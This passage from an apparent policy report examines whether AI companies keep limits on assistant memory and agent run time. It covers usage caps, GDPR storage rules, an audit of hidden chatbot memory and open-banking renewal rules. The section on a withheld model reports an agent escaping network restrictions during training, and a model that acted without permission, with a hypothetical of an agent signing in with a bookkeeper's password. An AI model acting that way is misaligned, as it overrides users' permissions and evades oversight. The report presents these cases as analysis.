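Both Bing Chat caps rose sixfold in about three and a half months. The March figures come from Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), and the June figures come from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

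By June the cap was 30 turns, which hardly restricted anyone. Roughly 99% of the conversations in Microsoft's original data had fewer than 50 messages, or 25 turns if Microsoft counted each side's contribution as a message.

ChatGPT did not end conversations after five turns, so users annoyed by Bing could switch to it. Competition probably led Microsoft to raise its cap sooner, but the cap would have been short-lived anyway, because Microsoft had introduced it to deal with a technical fault and had no reason to keep it once the replies improved. When Microsoft raised the cap in March, its executive Yusuf Mehdi credited engineers' steady progress on quality.

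### Anthropic's weekly caps

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work on a software project for hours without supervision. By the summer of 2025, some subscribers were running it continuously in the background. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic reported that one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands" in model usage, at least a hundred times the plan's price.

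On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly usage limits to its existing limits, which reset every five hours. The company estimated that the weekly limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. VentureBeat reported that many developers objected, saying Anthropic was punishing other users for the actions of a few. It also noted that businesses with long-running projects could reach the limits much faster.

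Rivals had little reason to exploit this discontent. Offering unlimited use for a flat fee would have attracted the customers whose agents never stop, and they cost the most to serve. Companies are often glad to lose customers who leave over a weekly cap, but those who leave over memory expiry may be profitable.

The caps lasted eight and a half months, until Anthropic got more computing power. In May 2026, its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers.

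From 13 May, Anthropic also raised the weekly limits by 50% as a temporary promotion. It extended the promotion to 19 July (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and later to 14 September, when a permanent increase of 25% over the original limit replaced it. Subscribers' limits therefore fell from 150% to 125% of the original, a cut of about 17% (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026).

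The announcement drew 5.4 million views and a correction from other X users, though Anthropic had stated the 17% cut in the same thread. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, the blogger paddo (2026) counts four end dates in four months and writes that "a promotion that lasts that long is the product". He thinks people were wrong to treat 150 as the baseline, but that their mistake was understandable. A company that suspended memory expiry for four months would probably face the same reaction when it brought expiry back.

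Competition appears to have had more influence on a different restriction. Anthropic had planned to remove Claude Fable 5, one of its most expensive models, from subscriptions. In July 2026 it decided to keep Fable in its Max and Team Premium plans at half the normal limits, while subscribers on cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by usage. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* says Anthropic partly reversed its plan because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which offered similar performance at a third of the cost. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 access plans change from July 20* gives the same explanation and adds pressure from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both outlets are inferring Anthropic's motive.

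A weekly cap, like a cap on run length, doesn't limit how long an agent stays in use. Subscribers who reach it can buy more usage, so for anyone willing to pay, the cap only makes heavy use more expensive.

### Whether cost caps survive cheaper agents

Engineers are steadily reducing the need for cost caps. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long-horizon coding benchmark. On typical workloads it cost 40% less. A long task that used to cost ten times as much as a typical one would therefore now cost about 3.7 times as much.

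Suppose a subscriber's weekly allowance used to cover ten long tasks with Opus 5. With Opus 5.5 it covers about 45, and the permanent 25% increase brings the total to about 57. To keep the agent to ten tasks, Anthropic would have to cut the original allowance by 78%, and subscribers complained loudly about a cut of 17%. This calculation assumes that Anthropic measures the allowance by cost, which is uncertain because it doesn't publish fixed token numbers.

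In the two-company model, if a limit saved 78% less computing, a company that set one when its rival did not could lose only about 7% of its customers, rather than about 14%, before the limit left it worse off.

The 78% figure may not be typical. It comes from one benchmark, and Anthropic, which quotes it in its guide to always-on agents, wants developers to run those agents on Claude. Results on coding tasks with a clear test of success may also be poor evidence of how well an agent handles work such as reading email.

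Cheaper tasks don't necessarily mean a smaller bill. A developer who used to run one agent may run five at once, and a roughly 4.5-fold increase in usage would cancel the saving. The best models can also be expensive, as Fable 5 was. Caps will probably remain for people who run many agents on the strongest model available, because Anthropic says it based the September limits on how much capacity it can sustainably provide. They will barely affect an agent that checks a phone bill once a day on a cheaper model.

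### Lawsuits over teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and some users keep up a relationship with one for months. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they would be limited to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had harmed teenagers, and legislators were considering rules on companion chatbots for minors.

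General assistants such as ChatGPT continued to accept teenagers, so a sixteen-year-old who wanted a long conversation could have one there. But Character.AI was still just as exposed to lawsuits over its own product. Such lawsuits work much like the penalty in the two-company model, which makes a limit worthwhile whatever the rival does.

Character.AI still let adults chat without limit, so it gave up only part of its business. A company would need to face a much larger legal threat to justify ending open-ended chat for everyone. How well the limit on minors works also depends on how accurately the company can tell a sixteen-year-old from an adult.

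### Anthropic's own commitments

Anthropic gave Claude persistent memory in September 2025 for workplace customers and in October for individual subscribers, about a year after OpenAI opened saved memories to most ChatGPT users. The delay is weak evidence of a deliberate limit, because a company can also be late when it has other priorities or too little computing power.

In August 2025 Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train models on their chats. For those who agreed, it extended data retention from 30 days to five years. The company said that models take years to develop and that longer retention would help it detect misuse. OpenAI was already training on consumer chats unless users opted out, so Anthropic had been giving up a kind of data that a rival was using.

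The case shows how a strict limit can become a user setting. People who refused to let their chats be used for training kept the 30-day retention period, and everyone who accepted, including those who clicked through without reading, moved to five years. Keeping transcripts longer doesn't necessarily give the assistant more memory, because it may never consult them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a broader pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

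Anthropic's pledge to pause model development under certain conditions is the most direct test here of whether a company will limit itself when its rivals have not, although it did not cover how long an assistant remembers or runs. The pledge lasted nearly two and a half years, perhaps because it required little of the company until those conditions arose. By 2026 Anthropic had made its restraint depend on its position relative to competitors, which is roughly what the two-company model predicts.

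### A model withheld and an agent launched

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks and later restored it with monitoring. In September an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and temporarily halted other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

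Each pause ended once OpenAI had a new control. Monitoring lets people see what a model does, and cutting off internet access restricts what it can reach, but a model could work for weeks under either.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told journalists that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. But it fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what it had done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her describing the problem as finding the right line between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) paraphrases her as saying that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence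 at completing tasks against unauthorized actions.

Persistence here means not giving up on a task. Suppose the accounting system rejects the invoice agent's password. An agent that gives up too easily stops, and nobody learns that the reminders never went out. An overly persistent agent finds the bookkeeper's password in an old email and signs in with it. The owner would want the agent to report the problem and wait. According to Digital Trends, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra could be overly persistent, continuing without asking permission and using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

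This matters more for an agent that runs without supervision, because it meets more obstacles and fewer people see how it gets past them. An end date would limit how many obstacles the agent meets before somebody reviews its work, though it would not make the agent respect its permissions.

The commercial pressure was strong. Muse was growing quickly, and OpenAI launched Dots the day after announcing that it was withholding the new model. Sam Altman avoided the subject in his keynote but said in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI was investing more in the safety, security and monitoring of agents (CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026).

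The two decisions are more consistent than their timing suggests. Dots run on the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and a successor that is worse at staying within its permissions would be a poor choice for an agent with access to someone's accounts. But GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, so OpenAI was offering an agent with no end date on a model the public had used for less than four weeks.

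OpenAI put limits on Dots, such as read-only tools for unsolicited research and required approval for purchases. TechSpot adds that follow-up actions go through separate checks and that users must change their own passwords. These limits restrict what a Dot may do, but not its lifetime.

Limits on an agent's actions are also easier for a company to keep than end dates. Approving a purchase takes the user a few seconds and spares OpenAI some disputes over mistaken orders. With an end date, OpenAI would lose an active user each time somebody forgot to renew.

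OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after it had planned to release the model's predecessor. It promoted Astra as its most capable model for complex professional projects and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

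Altman has said that he would accept a far larger sacrifice. In an interview with Fortune, reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he said he would be happy to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest" but for the good of humanity. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him as expecting OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than either remark because it involved an actual sacrifice, though a modest one, since OpenAI already had a flagship model on sale.

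It is hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra out of conviction or concern for its reputation. The company was under scrutiny for a series of incidents, so either motive would have led to the same decision. ITPro notes that most of those incidents happened during internal evaluations, not customer use. Withholding a release does little to prevent such incidents, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. A limit that outlasted the public attention would be stronger evidence of conviction.

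### How far nine cases can be trusted

Seven of these nine cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a lot about their own decisions and get more press coverage than smaller companies. The sample also favours limits that changed. Reporters write about a cap when a company introduces it, when users complain and when the company raises it. A time limit that works for years without complaint produces no further news, so failures are probably overrepresented.

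A different selection of examples could also have made companies' restraint look stronger. ITPro mentions Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to approved organizations, and an early GPT model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. Including them would have given more weight to decisions about releasing models, which already make up much of the sample and only indirectly concern how long an assistant remembers or runs.

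The labels in the table are judgments made after the outcome was known, which risks circular reasoning. A limit might be attributed to cost or law because it survived, or to conviction because it collapsed. Several limits also had more than one reason behind them. Microsoft's cap, for instance, protected the company's reputation and also dealt with a real technical fault.

None of the nine involves memory that expires by default or an agent's mandate that lapses unless renewed. A researcher could build a better sample by listing every limit on memory, run length and access in the main assistants' product documentation on a given day, then checking two years later which ones remained. That would include the limits nobody complained about and show whether limits on duration really disappear faster than limits on action.

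## Data protection law and how long an assistant may remember

European law may already require something close to memory expiry. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018 and survives largely unchanged in UK law, forbids organizations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The regulation sets no fixed period. The limit depends on the organization's purpose for the data, and the organization chooses that purpose.

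### The rules that apply to memory

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the general principles. Purpose limitation means a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimization limits it to the data those purposes require, and storage limitation means it may keep data that identify a person only for as long as the purposes require. The company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with these principles.

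Suppose the invoice agent has noted that a customer pays after the second reminder, and that her bookkeeper was ill in March. The first note is useful for as long as the design firm sends her invoices. The second explains one late payment, so the firm has little reason to keep the note once the money arrives. (The GDPR also protects health data more strictly, so the firm may have had no right to record the illness.) Under the storage limitation principle, how long the firm may keep each fact therefore depends on what the fact is needed for. This suits the firm better than a flat 90-day expiry, but an outsider would find it much harder to check.

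Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws consent. The right belongs to the person the data is about, so the bookkeeper could request erasure even though she has never used the agent. The right has exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims.

Article 20 lets people take their data to another provider if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The right covers data that the person provided, which European regulators have interpreted to include data a company observes, such as a record of someone's activity, but not data it infers. It would therefore cover a user's chats but probably not a profile inferred from them. The import tools described earlier can carry over more than Article 20 requires.

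Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by default, which means that a product's default settings may allow it to process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The requirement covers how long data is stored as well as how much is processed. This limit on storage is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring memory expiry. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 5 and 2% for breaching Article 25.

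### A purpose with no end date

A company could try to avoid these limits by stating its purpose as lifelong personalization. It could then argue that any detail might become useful one day, so it needs to keep the data for the user's lifetime. Sam Altman came close to stating this purpose in April 2025, when he announced that ChatGPT could draw on all past chats. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025), he wrote of AI systems that "get to know you over your life".

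The argument has some force. The woman with rheumatoid arthritis needs her assistant to remember a flare from two years ago, and nobody could have known at the time which details would matter.

A company's purpose for keeping personal data has to be specific. In a 2013 opinion, European data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague, and lifelong personalization seems hardly more specific. A company would probably have to divide it into narrower purposes, such as suggesting recipes or preparing for medical appointments. Some of those would end, and the company would then have to delete the data kept for them.

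In October 2024, in a dispute between Meta and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the data it holds on a person for targeted advertising without any time limit or distinction between types of data. A company could argue that an assistant's memory is different, because people who switch it on want the assistant to know them, while most users don't request advertising.

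Whether an assistant needs to remember everything is partly a technical question. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied it using 20 fictional users with simulated chat histories averaging 17 months. One user might ask for recipes only occasionally but plan a honeymoon over many conversations, while another might do the reverse. The study assumed that stable facts about a user should be kept until they changed, and project notes at least until the project ended.

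With a fixed amount of storage, the software retained more of the important information when it knew which conversations were one-off requests and stored nothing from them. A regulator could cite this as evidence that good personalization doesn't require keeping everything. The gains were small when the software had to guess which conversations to skip, so a company could argue that it can't yet tell what to discard. In Sumida and colleagues' diary study, users were about as satisfied when the chatbot had only a summary, which supports the regulator's position on old transcripts.

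The legal blog Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* warns companies that keeping a lot of data "just in case" or to "optimize performance" can conflict with purpose limitation and data minimization.

The argument that an assistant serves a lifelong purpose would probably justify keeping a health file that a user deliberately maintains, but not keeping every chat by default. The GDPR's preamble also allows a company to set a date for reviewing data instead of deleting it. A yearly review might satisfy a regulator, though an automatic review that always led to keeping the data would achieve nothing.

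### What the authorities have said about agents

Several data protection authorities have addressed AI agents since late 2025. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026) lists documents from the UK, Spanish and Turkish authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Spain's authority, the AEPD, gives the most practical advice on memory.

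The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) tells organizations to store only what an agent needs. It recommends strict retention periods that differ by category of data, expiry periods for long-term memory, and automatic removal of unused or outdated entries. It also suggests letting users switch persistent memory off, which it distinguishes from telling an agent in a prompt to ignore what it has stored.

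One of the AEPD's examples is a customer service agent that saves old complaints to handle new ones better. The organization has to ask whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for this. Often it won't, since knowing that a certain refund form confuses people is just as useful without anyone's name attached.

The guidance tells organizations to build expiry into their systems, but it expressly excludes domestic use. A design firm that runs an invoice agent should follow it, but it doesn't directly address someone at home who asks a Dot to watch the phone bill. The GDPR still applies to the company providing that Dot, even if the user is acting privately. In October 2026, the AEPD published separate advice for users. According to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), it urged them to set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent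 authorization, and review the agents' memory and history themselves.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described its January 2026 report on agentic AI as early thoughts, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. In a November blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, ICO executive director Malcolm (2026) told companies to build in privacy by design and default from the outset. He promised action against those that rush to market without meaningful user controls. The ICO expects to publish its guidance in spring 2027, by which time Muse will have been available in the UK for several months.

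Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the most important regulator for the large American companies, many of which have their European headquarters there. The observations on AI in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimization, children and automated decisions. Storage periods don't have their own heading, though they may come up under minimization.

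The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, has addressed the subject indirectly. In 2025 it ran a coordinated enforcement exercise on the right to erasure and widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. None of the five sets of guidelines listed there concerns assistants' memory. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, may address it more directly. Its draft guidelines cover chatbot memory specifically and were due for adoption in November 2026, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026).

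### The ForgetMeNot audit

Advice to set retention periods is of limited use if nobody can tell what an assistant has retained. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026.

The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, such as a medical condition, an income and a home address. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. Software posing as these people then chatted with each assistant, mentioning the attributes in passing while asking for help with everyday tasks. In the main version, the software never asked the assistant to remember anything.

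Next, the researchers deleted the chat history but left persistent memory in place. They looked for each attribute in the memory settings that users can see, then asked the assistant about it directly, for example whether it remembered the person's blood type. They also asked more generally what the assistant remembered. The researchers counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods revealed it.

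| Assistant | Attributes stored, out of 83 | Visible in memory settings | Revealed by specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 59 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 40 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 21 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, and Replika's total is inferred from the average. Specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the memory settings did. Jarin and colleagues describe the gap as about 20%, which understates it. On average, the assistants stored 49% of the attributes and displayed 21%, so users could see less than half of what the audit found.

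Asking an assistant what it remembers did not help much either. ChatGPT mentioned 26 attributes when asked, and Claude mentioned five.

Ordinary pasted text could also add to memory. In a second version of the test, the invented person pasted an email or document containing words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The stored share rose by 25 percentage points for Copilot and 16 for Claude. Claude stored half of the identifiers, including phone numbers and email addresses, after storing none in the first version.

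Finally, the researchers deleted the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT disclosed the deleted attribute in 26.7% of its answers to specific questions, Copilot in 23.8% and Replika in 13.4%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none, though Gemini disclosed some under trickier prompts. ChatGPT still had information about a history of ulcerative colitis and drug use.

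Forty-eight hours is too short a delay to prove that a company broke its promises. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what it has learned from them for deletion within 30 days. The GDPR generally gives a company a month to respond to an erasure request. Some of the hidden memory could also have come from chats that the companies had not finished deleting, rather than from a secret profile. Repeating the questions after five or six weeks would help settle both points.

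The audit has other limits. It covered two invented people over two months, and the companies may have changed their products since. Some attributes, such as gender, are easier to guess than a rare illness. But the researchers used fairly simple questions, and a more determined attempt might have uncovered more.

### Checking that a memory has expired

Users can't check when a memory is deleted if they can't see it. If a company promises to delete everything after 90 days, an empty settings page on day 91 is evidence of deletion only if the page listed the user's memories before then. In the audit, Gemini's and Copilot's settings pages showed none.

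An outside auditor could tell an assistant an unusual fact, wait until the retention limit has passed, and ask about it. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the company had kept the fact, but a wrong answer would prove little, because an assistant may deny having information that it still holds. Copilot denied knowing an invented person's birth date when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a differently worded prompt. Outside auditors can therefore catch some companies that break a limit, but they can't confirm that a company complies. A regulator with legal powers to inspect the company's systems can check compliance much more thoroughly.

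Deletion may also be difficult. Vector databases store text in a form that software can search by meaning, and the law firm Freeths says in *The autonomous governance frontier* that removing specific data points from them is hard to do without making the agent less useful. Synthesized profiles pose a similar problem.

Jarin and colleagues finished collecting data before Meta released Muse, so their audit doesn't show what happens when a user deletes a conversation with Muse. If Muse kept a fact from the deleted conversation, that fact would still be personal data, and the user could ask Meta to erase it. Meta might argue that deleting a conversation only removes the transcript, but that argument would be weak if nothing on the screen warned the user that Muse would keep the fact.

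Jarin and colleagues recommend that companies disclose all the information about a user that can influence an agent's behaviour. They also want deletion to mean that the information no longer affects anything the agent does. The same standard would be a good test of whether information has expired.

### Two late arrivals in Europe

OpenAI has twice released a persistent feature in the US before offering it to ordinary subscribers in Europe. In April 2025, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a version of ChatGPT that could recall past chats, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which includes all EU countries. Neowin reported that users could not view or delete these new memories selectively. That would have been hard to defend under the GDPR's rights to access and erasure, which may be why OpenAI held the feature back, though this is an inference.

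The feature appears to have reached European subscribers about a month later, off by default, though it was on by default elsewhere. If so, the law may have affected the default setting as well as the release date. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention a shorter retention period for Europeans, though it says controls can vary by region.

Similarly, individual Pro subscribers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland could not use Dots when they launched on 29 September 2026. Newsbricks (2026) attributes this to local regulation without naming a law, so the cause may have been rules on payments or automated actions rather than privacy. The exclusion it describes covers individuals, not organizations, possibly because under the GDPR a business customer usually carries the main responsibility for data its staff put into such a service.

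Keverenge's headline describes the December release to Plus subscribers as "worldwide." If that includes the EU, individual Europeans waited about nine weeks for access. Nothing in the coverage suggests that European Dots forget sooner or stop earlier than American ones.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

Other parts of the law can require a company to keep data that its users want deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

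OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The court order suspended this for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for many developers, but exempted Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI objected, but a district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, though logs it had already saved under the order were not automatically deleted.

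OpenAI had to keep the preserved logs separate and ChatGPT didn't consult them, so they were not persistent memory. But they could leak, and lawyers could ask to see them. A company that makes memories expire after 90 days could receive a similar order and have to suspend deletion for everyone. But the company couldn't hand over what it had already deleted, so expiry would still protect users' older conversations.

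### What American privacy law adds

The US has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal law protects children under 13 online.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government allegations that it had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act by keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default. The government also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete information, it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. A company whose assistant deletes a chat but keeps a profile built from it could face a similar accusation. The Federal Trade Commission has since amended its children's privacy rules to explicitly forbid indefinite retention, with compliance required from April 2026.

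For adults, the main limits come from the states. California requires larger companies to tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they will decide, and forbids keeping it longer than is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. This has the same weakness as the GDPR, since the company writes the purpose. California's right to deletion is also narrower than the GDPR's in one respect. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover what an assistant inferred.

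The FTC's power over deception creates a legal risk for companies that promise to limit how long their assistants remember. If a company advertises a 90-day memory but its summaries last for a year, it has misled its customers and the FTC can take action. A rival that promises adults no expiry date avoids this risk. A company that wants to offer expiry therefore needs to be sure that its software forgets on schedule, and the audit suggests that several leading assistants are not ready for that promise.

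## Rules on how long an agent may run and when permission must be renewed

Data protection law covers the information an agent keeps, but an agent that keeps very little can still run for years. No law in force in the EU, the UK, the US or China appears to cap how long a general-purpose agent may run or make its permission expire. Some laws require companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations. A closer parallel is a European banking rule that made people renew a company's access to their account data every 90 days. The rule applied to a whole market, and some affected companies reported how many customers they lost.

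### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Once it applies, providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

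Unlike an expiry date, a stop button lets an agent keep running if its owner does nothing. Article 14 would allow a high-risk agent to run for ten years on its original instructions, provided that a competent person could stop it at any time. This requirement makes long operation somewhat more expensive, because the organization using the agent must supply that person throughout.

Most always-on agents will probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include tasks such as chasing a design firm's business customers for payment or monitoring a phone bill.

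The Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one behind Dots, to document those models and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer might conclude that long unattended operation is one of those risks and limit it, but the Act doesn't require it to. The Act does require organizations using a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months, which would help an investigator reconstruct what a long-running agent had done.

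Guidance on agents goes a little further than the law. As described in the previous section, the Spanish data protection authority warned users against giving agents permanent authorization, but its advice is not binding. In July 2026 the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for AI agents that make payments. The government wants Britain to lead the world in such payments, so it could well loosen the rules.

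### Reminders for people who talk to chatbots

Time does appear in the laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

| Rule | Who gets a reminder | When | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Every user | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | Every three hours | January 2026 |
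| China's measures on human-like AI services | Every user | After two hours of continuous use | 15 July 2026 |

New York requires a notice "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions" telling users that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law, but users can't sue (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

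California's bill was originally broader. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July 2025 required reminders for every user. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. A coalition including two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill. The final text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires the reminder only for known minors, adds a reminder to take a break, and drops the rule on rewards. These changes removed the parts of the bill that would have reduced user engagement the most, though the coalition's opposition may not have been the cause.

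Five Chinese government bodies published their measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*. The break reminder is a small part of them. Just Security reports that Article 8 forbids providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that create emotional dependence, and that providers must build a mode for minors with time limits. The final measures exclude customer service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so they would probably not cover a Chinese firm's invoice agent.

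All three laws count how long a person spends in conversation, not how long the software runs. Someone in New York who starts chatting to a companion at eight in the evening gets a notice then and another at eleven, but can keep chatting until morning. A Dot that monitors a phone bill for a year never triggers a notice because no conversation is taking place. Even if the laws covered the Dot, it would keep working whether or not anyone read the notice.

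The reminders make more sense as a response to emotional attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people start treating a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't, and that a reminder interrupts this. To limit how long a chatbot runs, legislators would have to add a consequence, such as stopping the chatbot until the user replies.

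The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the Chinese rules approached. Break reminders are easy to add, so the companies were more likely worried about the broader duties. A provider that lets users create thousands of characters would find it hard to ensure that none of them encourages dependence. If that was the reason, the vague duty to avoid encouraging dependence affected these products far more than the required reminder interval.

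### Ninety days of access to a bank account

Open banking lets customers give other companies access to their bank data. For example, a budgeting app can show balances from three banks on one screen, and accounting software can match incoming payments to invoices. PSD2, the EU's second Payment Services Directive, gave customers this right, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

Under the same legislation, banks must check a customer's identity with at least two different credentials, such as a password and a fingerprint, which is called strong customer authentication. In principle, banks had to do this every time someone viewed the account, whether directly or through an app. An exemption let them skip the check if the customer had passed one within the past 90 days. Companies later fought this 90-day rule, though it was a relaxation of a much stricter one.

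*Explaining changes to the 90 day rule for open banking access* (Wilson, 2022) describes how the rule worked. The customer agreed to share data, and the app sent them to their bank to prove their identity. The bank then issued tokens, digital keys that let the app collect data without the customer's password. After 90 days the tokens stopped working, so the app could not collect more data until the customer repeated the bank's check.

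The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, wanted the repeated checks to make customers reconsider sharing their data. *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper by Open Banking, the UK's standards body, quotes this explanation but concentrates on the burden of renewing. Each pairing of an app with a bank had its own 90-day period, and making a payment didn't restart it. Someone who had connected three banks to both a budgeting app and accounting software therefore had six separate deadlines, or about 24 renewals a year.

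The rules also limited an app to collecting data four times a day when the customer was not actively viewing or refreshing it, unless the bank agreed to more with the customer's consent. This is probably the closest any law comes to limiting software that runs unattended. An invoice agent that checked for payments through such a connection would have to observe both limits, although they were not written with AI in mind.

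### How many customers the renewals cost

Open Banking published figures from one provider that had been measuring its losses for more than six months. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement* reports that the FCA later cited higher figures from a trade association. Wilson, who worked for TrueLayer, which sells open banking connections, gave the highest figure.

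| Reported by | What the figure measures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, through Open Banking | Active customers lost every 90 days | About 13% |
| The same provider | Connections broken, compared with screen scraping | About 30% |
| A trade association, through the FCA | Customers lost at the 90-day mark | 20–40% |
| Wilson, citing many businesses | Customers who give up when asked to re-authenticate | Above 50% |

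The same provider lost 13% of its customers and 30% of its connections, perhaps because a customer with three banks who renews access to only two loses one connection but still uses the app. The 13% also includes people who would have left anyway.

The comparison with screen scraping is the most informative because screen-scraping customers serve as a rough control group. Screen scraping is an older method in which software logs in with the customer's own password and needs no renewal. Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups of customers may have differed in other ways.

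The companies that supplied these numbers wanted the rule removed. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) says the regulator knew of no data for predicting how much churn would fall and did not quantify the benefits of changing the rule.

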